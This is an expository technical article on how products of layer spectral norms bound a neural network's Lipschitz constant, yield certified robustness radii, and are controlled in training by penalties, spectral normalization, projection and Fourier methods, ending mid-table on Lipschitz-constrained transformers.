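# Products of layer norms in neural network training: penalties, constraints and robustness certificates

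## How layer norms give a certified radius

A neural network classifier passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a sequence of layers and gives each possible class a score. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights learned in training, then apply a simple nonlinear function. Each matrix has a norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of these norms over all the layers caps how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

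Since about 2017, researchers have trained networks with penalties or hard constraints on the product of their layer norms. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review work that links this product to how well networks generalize and how stably they train. The product's most demanding use is in robustness certificates. A certificate is a proof, computed for one particular input, that no change to that input below a stated size can alter the network's answer.

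The demand for such proofs comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimization to look for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried in every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the images hardly readable, while tailored distortions of about 0.06 brought it to zero. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks later broke a good number of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019)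 recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Researchers want proofs because failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

### Why the norms multiply

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs. In symbols, $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

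for all $x$ and $x'$, with distance in the ordinary Euclidean sense. The constant is global if it covers every pair of inputs, and local if it covers only inputs near one particular point.

A linear layer $x \mapsto Wx+b$ maps two inputs $x$ and $x'$ to outputs that differ by $W(x-x')$, since the offset $b$ cancels. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, which is the largest singular value of $W$, also called the spectral norm, $\|W\|$. The same holds for a convolution, which is also a linear map, although its norm takes more work to estimate. The most common activation function between linear layers is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

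Now put one layer after another. If $f$ comes first and $g$ second, then $f$ enlarges the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $L_f$, and $g$ enlarges whatever distance it receives by at most $L_g$:

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Repeating the step through $K$ layers gives the product bound, $L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|$.

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to apply this to deep networks. For AlexNet's eight weight layers, they computed upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. These multiply to about 790,000, leaving out the network's normalization layers. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues point out in *Parseval Networks* (2017) that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers of norm 2, for example, allow a factor of 1,024.

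The product of the layer norms is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a perturbation, and the network may never reach it. A perturbation grows by the full product only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most, and so on through the last layer, with no ReLU zeroing any part of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

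A residual block, which adds its input back to its output, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus the constant of the part it wraps. Dot-product attention, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, has no finite global constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input. So the certificates that follow do not cover standard transformers. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

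### From margin to radius

The scores that a classifier gives its classes are its logits. A final function, the softmax, usually turns them into probabilities, but it preserves their order, so a proof about the logits is enough. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit. (When there is a known label to check against, as in training, the correct class takes the place of the predicted one.)

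A two-class linear classifier chooses the class by the sign of the score $w\cdot x+b$. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is exactly $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$, the magnitude of the score divided by the fastest rate at which it can change as $x$ moves. The certificate for a deep network uses the same division, but with an upper bound on the rate, so it gives a lower bound on the distance.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the version of the certificate that most later work uses, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of logits, $L$ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $F$, $y$ the predicted class, $j$ any other class, and $\delta$ a perturbation.

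1. By the definition of $L$, the whole logit vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$.
2. Call the change in the winner's logit $a$ and the change in the rival's $b$. The squared length of the whole movement is the sum of the squared changes in all the logits, so these two alone satisfy $a^2+b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$.
3. The gap between winner and rival changes by $a-b$, so it shrinks by at most $|a|+|b|$.
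4. For any two numbers, $(|a|+|b|)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$. Hence $|a|+|b| \le \sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$.
5. The gap started out at least as large as the margin. It is therefore still positive after the perturbation whenever

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The argument holds for every rival $j$, so no class can overtake the winner within that distance. This is the certified radius.

The $\sqrt2$ enters at step 4. Equality there requires the winning logit to fall and the rival logit to rise by the same amount while the other logits stay fixed. If the output vector changes by a length of 1, the gap shrinks most when the winning logit falls by $1/\sqrt2$ and the rival rises by $1/\sqrt2$, which reduces the gap by $\sqrt2$. The factor depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Luo and colleagues give it as $2^{1-1/p}$ for the $p$-norm, which is 2 when the size of a perturbation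 is its largest change to any single pixel.

The certified radius depends on the margin and the Lipschitz constant only through their ratio. Dividing the last layer's weights by a thousand divides both by a thousand, so every prediction and certified radius stays the same. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this to argue that limiting the Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself for robustness.

### Using the last layer's rows

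The proof treats all pairs of logits alike, as if any two of them could move apart at the maximum rate. In most networks the last layer is linear, so one can see how fast each particular pair moves. Write $h(x)$ for the output of everything before the last layer, with Lipschitz constant at most $L_{\text{sub}}$, and $w_i$ for the row of the last weight matrix that produces logit $i$. The gap between classes $y$ and $j$ is then $(w_y-w_j)\cdot h(x)$ plus a constant. Since $h$ moves by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|\delta\|$, the gap changes by at most $\|w_y-w_j\|\,L_{\text{sub}}\,\|\delta\|$. The certified radius becomes

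$$\min_{j\neq y}\ \frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)}{L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y-w_j\|}.$$

This version replaces $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the last layer with $\|w_y-w_j\|$, the length of the difference between two rows of its weight matrix. This length is never larger, because $w_y-w_j$ is the transpose of that matrix applied to a vector with $+1$ at class $y$ and $-1$ at class $j$, which has length $\sqrt2$. So with the product bound for the earlier layers, the certified radius is at least as large as in the first version on every input. The minimum has to run over all the rival classes, not just the runner-up, because a lower-scoring class whose row differs more from $w_y$ can give a smaller radius.

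Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, make a similar refinement, starting from a different formula. They first give each logit its own Lipschitz constant $K_i$ and assume that the winning logit falls and a rival rises at their maximum rates simultaneously, so the gap between them closes at a rate of up to $K_y+K_j$. They call this conservative and replace the sum with a Lipschitz constant for the difference of the two logits.

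### An example to check by hand

Take two inputs, two classes, and two layers with a ReLU between them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer maps the input $(2,1)$ to $(6,1)$. ReLU does not change this vector, and the second layer maps it to the logits $(6,2)$. The network predicts class 1 with a margin of 4.

The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the product bound is 6, but the true Lipschitz constant is 3. For positive inputs the network computes $(3x_1,\,2x_2)$, which stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, and negative inputs produce zeros. The bound is twice the true constant because the first layer stretches the first coordinate most and the second layer stretches the second coordinate most, so no input direction gets the maximum stretch from both layers.

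For the last-layer version, $L_{\text{sub}}$ is 3 and the difference between the rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ is $(1,-2)$, with length $\sqrt5$.

The exact distance is also within reach. The gap near this input is $3x_1-2x_2$, whose steepest rate of fall is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}=\sqrt{13}$. The nearest point where the two logits tie is about $(1.08,\,1.62)$, where both equal 3.23. Each radius is the margin of 4 divided by some bound on how fast the margin can shrink:

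| Method | Fastest possible shrinkage | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | $\sqrt2\times 6 = 8.49$ | 0.47 |
| Last-layer version | $3\times\sqrt5 = 6.71$ | 0.60 |
| True Lipschitz constant | $\sqrt2\times 3 = 4.24$ | 0.94 |
| Exact distance to the boundary | $\sqrt{13} = 3.61$ | 1.11 |

The cruder formula of Leino and colleagues uses a separate constant for each logit. It would bound these constants at 3 and 6 and give a radius of 4/9, or 0.44, which is smaller than any of the other radii. Even the true constant gives a radius smaller than the exact distance, because the factor $\sqrt2$ allows for both logits changing equally fast, and here the second changes more slowly.

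In this example, doubling the second row of $W_1$ and halving the second row of $W_2$ does not change the function the network computes, because scaling the input to a ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The matrices become $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ and the identity, so the product bound is now 3, which is the true constant. The product bound therefore depends on how the weights are scaled across layers, and two networks that agree on every input can have quite different certificates. This gives some reason to hope that training can tighten the bound without hurting the network's performance.

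Nobody can compute the last row of the table for a network of realistic size. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The product bound needs only one norm per layer, computed once after training, and each certificate then takes a subtraction and a division.

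### Certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to a single input. To compare whole networks, researchers fix a radius $\varepsilon$ and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Some papers call it verified-robust accuracy. It is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and robust at radius $\varepsilon$. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on the same share, since the attack can miss perturbations that change the classification.

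Both conditions are necessary. A network that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited radius at each one, but its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

A deployed network has no labels, but it can still compute a radius for whatever class it predicts, and that radius is valid whether or not the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can come with a proof that it will make the same mistake on every altered version of the photograph within that radius. Certified accuracy on a test set is also weak evidence of how the network handles other kinds of input, and a Euclidean radius does not cover changes such as a small rotation, which can alter many pixels by a lot.

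Certificates from layer norms are deterministic. If the number used for $L$ really is an upper bound, then no perturbation shorter than the radius changes the prediction, with no element of chance. The main rival method, randomized smoothing, gives a probabilistic guarantee. It replaces the network with a majority vote over many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning class has a vote share of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner cannot change within a radius of

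$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. There is a Lipschitz constant underneath this as well. Put a class's vote share through $\Phi^{-1}$ and the result, as a function of the input, has constant $1/\sigma$ whatever the network inside looks like. The gap between two such scores closes at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by that rate gives the formula.

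The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) states that the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the randomness of the certifying procedure. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), standard practice sets $\alpha$ to 0.001 and draws 100,000 noisy samples per image, which takes a lot of computation. Leino and colleagues timed both kinds of certificate on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Their method, which uses a global Lipschitz bound, took 0.4 seconds for the whole set, while smoothing took about ten hours. Smoothing has the major practical advantage that it works with any network.

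### What happens on an ordinary network

The layer-norm certificate is valid for any network whose layers have finite Lipschitz constants, including one trained in the usual way. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed it for such a network, a small digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using the sharper last-layer formula. The median certified radius was 0.012.

Cohen and colleagues calculate that a Euclidean radius of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels, the full range, in one pixel, or 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels. A radius of 0.012 allows a change of 3 levels in one pixel, or one level in each of nine pixels. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit image, that is about a tenth of a grey level per pixel, which rounding would remove when the image is saved in the usual format.

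The network was much more robust than its certified radius suggested. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97, about eighty times the certified radius. Leino and colleagues found the same mismatch on their own ordinarily trained digit classifier. An attack with perturbations of length up to 0.3 only reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 96.9%, but its certified accuracy at 0.3 was 0.0%.

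A better estimate of the constant would close part of this gap. Brau and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the inputs. It rewards high scores for the right class, and the easiest way to raise scores is often to scale up the weights. This raises the margin and the product bound together, so the radius stays about the same. For the formula to give a useful radius, training has to limit the norms while it widens the margins.

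## Spectral norm penalties and spectral normalization

The most direct way to limit the product bound is to limit each layer's spectral norm during training. Luo and colleagues count this as one of five families of Lipschitz control, alongside those that act on gradients, activation functions, class margins or the architecture. Three methods from 2017 and 2018 became the models for later work. One adds the norms to the training loss as a penalty, another divides each weight matrix by its norm, and the third scales a matrix down whenever an update pushes its norm above a cap. The methods were meant to improve accuracy on new data or make training more stable, and certificates came later. All three need every layer's spectral norm at every training step, so they depend on a fast way to estimate it.

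### Power iteration

A full singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm exactly, but running one for every layer at every update would slow training badly. Power iteration is much cheaper. It starts from a random vector $v$ and repeats two steps:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad v \leftarrow \frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|}.$$

The estimate of the norm is then $u^{\top}Wv$.

The starting vector is a mixture of the right singular vectors of $W$, the input directions that $W$ stretches by its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$. One round multiplies by $W$ and then by its transpose, which scales the share of direction $i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. After $t$ rounds, the share of direction $i$ relative to the top direction has been multiplied by $(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^{2t}$. The other directions' relative shares therefore shrink toward zero, and $u$ and $v$ approach the top left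 and right singular vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$. The method fails if the starting vector has no share of the top direction, but for a random start the probability of that is zero.

The speed of power iteration depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, and a starting vector with equal components along the two right singular vectors, the length of $Wv$ is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. If the singular values are 3 and 2.9, it is 2.95 at the start and still only 2.98 after ten rounds. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) points out that power iteration never overestimates the norm. The estimate is how much $W$ stretches one unit vector, and the norm is the largest such stretch. This matters for robustness certificates, which need an upper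 bound on the norm.

During training, one round per update is usually enough. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the top singular vectors barely turn, and one more round is enough to correct the vector left over from the previous update. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, found one round adequate in their experiments. So did Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, who tracked the norms of seven layers that their method was supposed to hold at 1. Most stayed between 1 and 1.05 throughout training, though the two widest layers were off by more than 0.1 early on.

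The argument is weakest when the two largest singular values are close, because a small update can then swap their order and leave the stored vector aligned with the second singular direction. The error is still small, because the estimate is then roughly the second singular value, which is close to the first.

A round of power iteration takes two matrix multiplications per layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues do both with automatic differentiation, since the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wv\|^2$ with respect to $v$ is $W^{\top}Wv$. This works for any linear layer. They put the overhead at about that of one more example in the training batch.

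### The gradient of the norm

To reduce a norm by gradient descent, one needs its derivative with respect to the weights. The largest singular value is $\sigma_1=u_1^{\top}Wv_1$. If $W$ changes by a small matrix $E$, the vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ also turn a little, but they already maximize this expression, so their turning has no first-order effect. The change in $\sigma_1$ is therefore $u_1^{\top}Ev_1$, which means that

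$$\frac{\partial \sigma_1}{\partial W}=u_1v_1^{\top}.$$

The gradient of the spectral norm is $u_1 v_1^\top$, the outer product of the top left and right singular vectors. Power iteration has already produced both vectors, so computing the gradient takes almost no extra work. The gradient does not exist when the two largest singular values are equal, but Yoshida and Miyato ignore this case because rounding errors keep computed singular values from being exactly equal.

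Subtracting a multiple of $u_1v_1^{\top}$ from $W$ lowers the top singular value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1, a step that reduces the top one by 10% gives 2.7 and 1.

### Penalty, division and projection

Yoshida and Miyato add a penalty to the usual training loss, half of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared spectral norms:

$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(W_k)^2.$$

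Here $\sigma(W_k)$ is the spectral norm of layer $k$, and $\lambda$, which Yoshida and Miyato set to 0.01, is the strength of the penalty. By the formula above, the penalty adds $\lambda\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$ to each layer's gradient. Weight decay, the standard penalty in deep learning, is the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. It therefore shrinks a matrix in every direction, and Yoshida and Miyato argue that this can make a network lose information about its input.

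The spectral penalty was meant to improve accuracy on unseen images. With batches of 4,096 training images, it gave the best test accuracy in all four combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-type network reached 88.5% with the spectral penalty, against 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with no penalty. With batches of 64, the results were mixed, and weight decay did slightly better on both networks trained on CIFAR-100.

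A penalty does not guarantee any particular norm. The value of $\lambda$ only sets the trade-off between training loss and smaller norms, and the final norms are unknown until training ends. Gouk and colleagues object that the method penalizes a sum, while the Lipschitz constant depends on a product. Two layers with norms 4 and 1 have the same product as two layers with norms of 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8. In a ReLU network, the optimizer can reduce the penalty by moving scale from one layer to another without changing the function or the product bound. Still, if the squared norms of $K$ layers add up to $S$, the product of the norms is at most $(S/K)^{K/2}$, so a sufficiently small sum does force a small product.

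Miyato and colleagues fix the norm instead. They were working on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. If the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, that gradient vanishes and the generator stops learning, so several groups had tried to limit the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization does this by replacing each weight matrix $W$ with

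$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}.$$

The network computes with $\bar W$, while the optimizer keeps and updates $W$. The gradient has to pass through the division. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\bar W$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\left(G-c\,u_1v_1^{\top}\right),$$

where $c$ is the sum of the entrywise products of $G$ and $\bar W$. Miyato and colleagues read the second term as a penalty on the top direction whose strength adjusts to the data. There is also a geometric way to see it. Multiplying $W$ by a constant leaves $\bar W$ unchanged, so the gradient can have no component along $W$ itself, and the second term removes exactly that component.

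On CIFAR-10 image generation, the method achieved a Fréchet inception distance of 29.3, compared with 40.2 for its main competitor, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at sampled points. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better.

Projection leaves a matrix alone until its norm goes over a limit. After each update, Gouk and colleagues replace $W$ with

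$$\frac{W}{\max\left(1,\ \|W\|/\lambda\right)},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the cap. If the norm is at most $\lambda$, nothing happens. Otherwise the whole matrix shrinks until its norm equals $\lambda$. A plain chain of $d$ layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda^d$. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel by learned factors, is itself a linear layer once training is over, and its norm is the largest of these factors divided by the channel's standard deviation. Gouk and colleagues cap that too. Leaving it out would make the bound meaningless, because the batch normalization layers could undo whatever the caps on the other layers achieve.

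| Method | Effect of each update | What holds at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Lowers the largest singular value a little | No preset limit on any norm |
| Division by the norm | The network uses $W/\sigma(W)$ | Every norm is 1, so the product bound is 1 |
| Projection | Scales $W$ down if its norm exceeds $\lambda$ | Every norm is at most $\lambda$, so the product bound is at most $\lambda^d$ |

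The last column assumes that the computed norm is the true norm of the layer. A certificate does not need any of these guarantees, because one can train a network with the penalty, compute its norms carefully afterward, and get radii that are just as valid. A hard constraint adds control over the size of the bound in advance.

In experiments by Gouk and colleagues, projection gave better test accuracy than the penalty in most settings, usually by a small amount. A VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.98% with projection, 87.30% with the penalty and 88.39% with neither. The large gains came from combining projection with batch normalization, which raised a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.17% to 70.19%. These accuracies are for unperturbed images, and the experiments did not include robustness certificates.

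In one of their smaller experiments, Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to fit $\sin(x)+\tfrac15\cos(19x)$, hoping that a moderate cap on each layer's norm would make the network follow the slow wave and ignore the fast one. Some caps did this. With a cap of 1 per layer, however, the networks did not even follow the sine, although its slope never exceeds 1. They attribute this to the optimization. Loss of signal in ReLU layers, which a later section covers, is another possible cause.

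### The norm of a convolution

For a fully connected layer, the weight matrix is the matrix of the linear map. The weights of a convolution instead form a small kernel, which the layer applies at every position of the image. A layer with $a$ input channels, $b$ output channels and a $3\times3$ kernel has $9ab$ weights. Arranging them in a matrix with $b$ rows and $9a$ columns gives the reshaped kernel, which maps one $3\times3$ patch of the input to one pixel of the output. The full linear map takes the whole image to the whole output. For a $32\times32$ image with 64 channels, its matrix is $65{,}536\times65{,}536$.

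Yoshida and Miyato run power iteration on the reshaped kernel because it is small. In the original paper on spectral normalization, Miyato and colleagues state that they treated the weights as a matrix with one row per output channel, which is the reshaped kernel. Their method therefore sets the norm of the patch map to 1 but does not determine the norm of the convolution. Brau and colleagues instead describe the divisor in spectral normalization as the norm of the whole convolution.

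The two norms differ because patches overlap. Write $W'$ for the reshaped kernel and $x_p$ for the patch of the input at position $p$. Let $n$ be the largest number of patches that any one input value belongs to. Then

$$\|\mathrm{Conv}(x)\|^2=\sum_p\|W'x_p\|^2\ \le\ \|W'\|^2\sum_p\|x_p\|^2\ \le\ n\,\|W'\|^2\,\|x\|^2.$$

The last step holds because the sum over patches counts each input value at most $n$ times. In the other direction, take an image that is zero except for one patch, and fill that patch with the pattern that $W'$ stretches most. The output at that position alone already has length $\|W'\|$ times the length of the input. Together these give the result that Tsuzuku and colleagues prove:

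$$\|W'\|\ \le\ \|\mathrm{Conv}\|\ \le\ \sqrt n\,\|W'\|.$$

With a $3\times3$ kernel that moves one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), an input value away from the edge belongs to nine patches, so the factor can reach 3. For example, if a layer with one input and one output channel has all nine weights equal to $1/3$, the reshaped kernel is a single row of length 1, so its norm is 1. But on an image of all ones, each output pixel away from the edge is $9\times\tfrac13=3$. A kernel with a single weight of 1 and eight zeros only copies or shifts the image, so the reshaped kernel and the layer both have norm 1.

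Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the norm of the convolution depends on stride and padding, and say that it differs from the norm they use only by a predefined constant. But the ratio of the two norms also depends on the weights, as the two kernels above show, and only its upper limit, $\sqrt n$, is fixed in advance.

The limits multiply across layers, as the norms do, so over ten such layers the factor is at most $3^{10}=59{,}049$. The discriminator that Miyato and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 had four convolutions with $3\times3$ kernels and stride 1, and three with $4\times4$ kernels and stride 2. In the stride-2 layers each input value belongs to at most four patches, so the factor is at most $\sqrt{4}=2$. Spectral normalization therefore guarantees only that this network's Lipschitz constant is at most $3^4\times2^3=648$, although its formula suggests 1. A network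 would come near the limit only if every layer responded most strongly to patterns that hardly vary across the image. The discrepancy may do little harm when training a generator, as the good images suggest. But a robustness certificate that used 1 as the constant could overstate a radius by a factor of several hundred.

The remedy is to run power iteration on the convolution itself, as Gouk and colleagues do, without constructing the big matrix $W$. Multiplying by $W$ is the same as applying the convolution, and multiplying by its transpose is the same as applying the transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already provide for computing gradients. This accounts for stride and padding automatically, since the iteration uses the network's own convolution.

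Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, measured the effect of this choice on an AlexNet-type network with two convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with a target norm of 1.60 per layer. With power iteration on the convolutions, both layers ended at 1.60. With the method of Miyato and colleagues, the reshaped kernels had norms of 1.60, but the convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. The product of the two convolutions' norms was therefore about 58 instead of 2.6, or 22 times too large.

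### Exact singular values by Fourier transform

Power iteration approximates one singular value. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) computes all of them exactly for a convolution with stride 1 that wraps around, meaning that a filter reaching past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.

A wrap-around convolution with one channel turns a wave of a given frequency into a wave of the same frequency, changing only its amplitude and phase. With $m$ channels, the layer also mixes the channels, and the mixing at each frequency is given by an $m\times m$ complex matrix. The entries of these matrices come from the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal and do not interact, so the singular values of the convolution are those of all these matrices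 combined, and the largest is the spectral norm.

For the $32\times32$ image with 64 channels, this replaces one matrix of size 65,536 with 1,024 matrices of size 64. For an image of $n\times n$ pixels with $m$ channels, the work drops from the order of $n^6m^3$ operations to $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$. Sedghi and colleagues implement the method in two lines of NumPy. The kernel with nine weights of $1/3$ is easy to check by hand. Its Fourier transform at frequency zero, where the wave is constant across the image, is the sum of the weights, 3.

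In practice, most layers pad the image with zeros or produce a smaller output instead of wrapping around, so the wrap-around values are an approximation for these layers. (Farnia and colleagues describe the method as one for zero padding, but the paper that introduced it assumes wrap-around.) *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes adjusting the wrap-around values for convolutions that do not wrap.

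A certificate needs an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded layer. One can be computed by placing the $32\times32$ image on a $33\times33$ grid that wraps around and filling the extra row and column with zeros. These zeros separate opposite edges of the image, so a $3\times3$ filter centred on any image pixel gives the same output as with zero padding. The zero-padded layer is therefore part of the wrap-around layer on the larger grid, and its norm cannot be greater. Running the same two lines for the larger grid gives the bound.

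Sedghi and colleagues also use the decomposition during training. Every 100 steps, they clip each layer's singular values to a chosen cap and rebuild the kernel. The rebuilt kernel is usually as large as the image, so they set all weights outside the original $3\times3$ window to zero, which can push the norm back above the cap. Alternating the two steps many times would converge to a kernel that satisfies both the cap and the window. They found that one pass usually came close, so they do one pass each time and let the alternation continue as training proceeds.

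On CIFAR-10, this reduced the test error of a 32-layer residual network from 6.2% to 5.3% with a cap of 0.5. A cap of 1.0 gave 5.5%, and a cap of 0.1 raised the error only to 6.7%, although the unclipped norms were between 2.5 and 2.8. The network had batch normalization with trainable scales after its convolutions, so these caps did not limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

They repeated the experiment with clipping applied to the reshaped kernel and got the same best accuracy. For accuracy alone, the wrong norm seems to work about as well as the right one, at least on this network. Clipping the reshaped kernel after every step was also slower, taking 14,490 seconds per 10,000 batches compared with 11,004 for the exact method. The choice of norm matters when someone uses it as a bound.

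### Accuracy under attack

The standard defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs each training image before the network learns from it. Networks trained this way tend to overfit, withstanding attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Farnia and colleagues tested whether spectral normalization narrows this gap. They had reason to expect it would, because the bounds they prove on the gap grow with the product of the layers' spectral norms.

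They capped the norm of every layer and chose the cap on a small validation set from four to six candidates. Their strongest attack takes 15 gradient steps within a Euclidean distance of 2.44, which was 5% of the average length of an image on their pixel scale. The figures below are test accuracies under that attack for networks that had trained against it, on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Without normalization | With normalization |
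|---|---|---|
| AlexNet type | 50% | 62% |
| Inception type | 53% | 58% |
| Residual network | 49% | 55% |

Spectral normalization lowered the AlexNet-type network's accuracy under attack from 99% to 92% on the training images but raised it from 48% to 60% on the test images, as expected when a constraint reduces overfitting. Other remedies for overfitting helped less, with test accuracy under attack reaching 55% with weight decay, 54% with batch normalization and 52% with dropout. Without adversarial training, the network scored 79% on clean images with or without spectral normalization. On handwritten digits, the gains were small or absent for several networks, since accuracy under attack was often already above 95%.

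Normalizing the reshaped kernel instead of the convolution gave 55%, between the results for no normalization and for normalizing the convolution. This is some evidence that the true norm also matters for robustness, though it comes from one network with one cap.

These are all accuracies under attack, so a better attack could lower them. One could compute certified radii from the product bound of the network with caps of 1.60, but Farnia and colleagues did not report any. The next section covers a comparison of norm penalties under a stronger attack.

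### Transformers with enforced bounds

Most of this work used convolutional image classifiers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) applies norm constraints to transformers, whose standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

They first compared seven ways to constrain weights, including weight decay, the spectral penalty and spectral normalization, under two optimizers: AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, and Muon, a newer optimizer that gives each update a small, known spectral norm. With Muon, even plain weight decay enforces a hard limit on the spectral norm of the weights. If each step first shrinks the norm by a factor of $1-\lambda\eta$, with learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, and then adds at most $\eta$, the norm cannot climb above $1/\lambda$, where the shrinkage and the addition balance. AdamW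 has no such limit because it does not control the spectral norm of its updates.

Over 2,400 training runs, Muon gave lower loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. When Muon was used in a closer comparison on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization and two new methods that clip large singular values came within one percentage point of the accuracy of weight decay alone, at a lower Lipschitz bound.

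Two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers both scored about 45% on clean images, but the constrained one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the ordinary one 7,618.8. The constrained one also lost accuracy more slowly under attack. These bounds use root-mean-square length, which is Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. Each network maps 3,072 pixel values to 10 logits, so its Euclidean bound is $\sqrt{10/3072}$ times as large, or about 0.87 for the constrained network and 435 for the ordinary one.

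For transformers, Newhouse and colleagues had to change the architecture. They removed layer normalization, which rescales activations and has no finite Lipschitz constant. They also made each residual connection a weighted average of a block's input and output, rather than their sum, so that a block with a constant of 1 keeps the total at 1. Finally, they scaled down the attention scores and limited the size of the input embeddings. Together with the weight caps, these two changes give attention a finite constant on the activations that can occur. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare, with a bound below 2, predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned.

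At 145 million parameters and on ordinary internet text, the trade-off was far worse:

| Constraint on the weights | Cap per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard architecture) | none | infinite | 39.4% |
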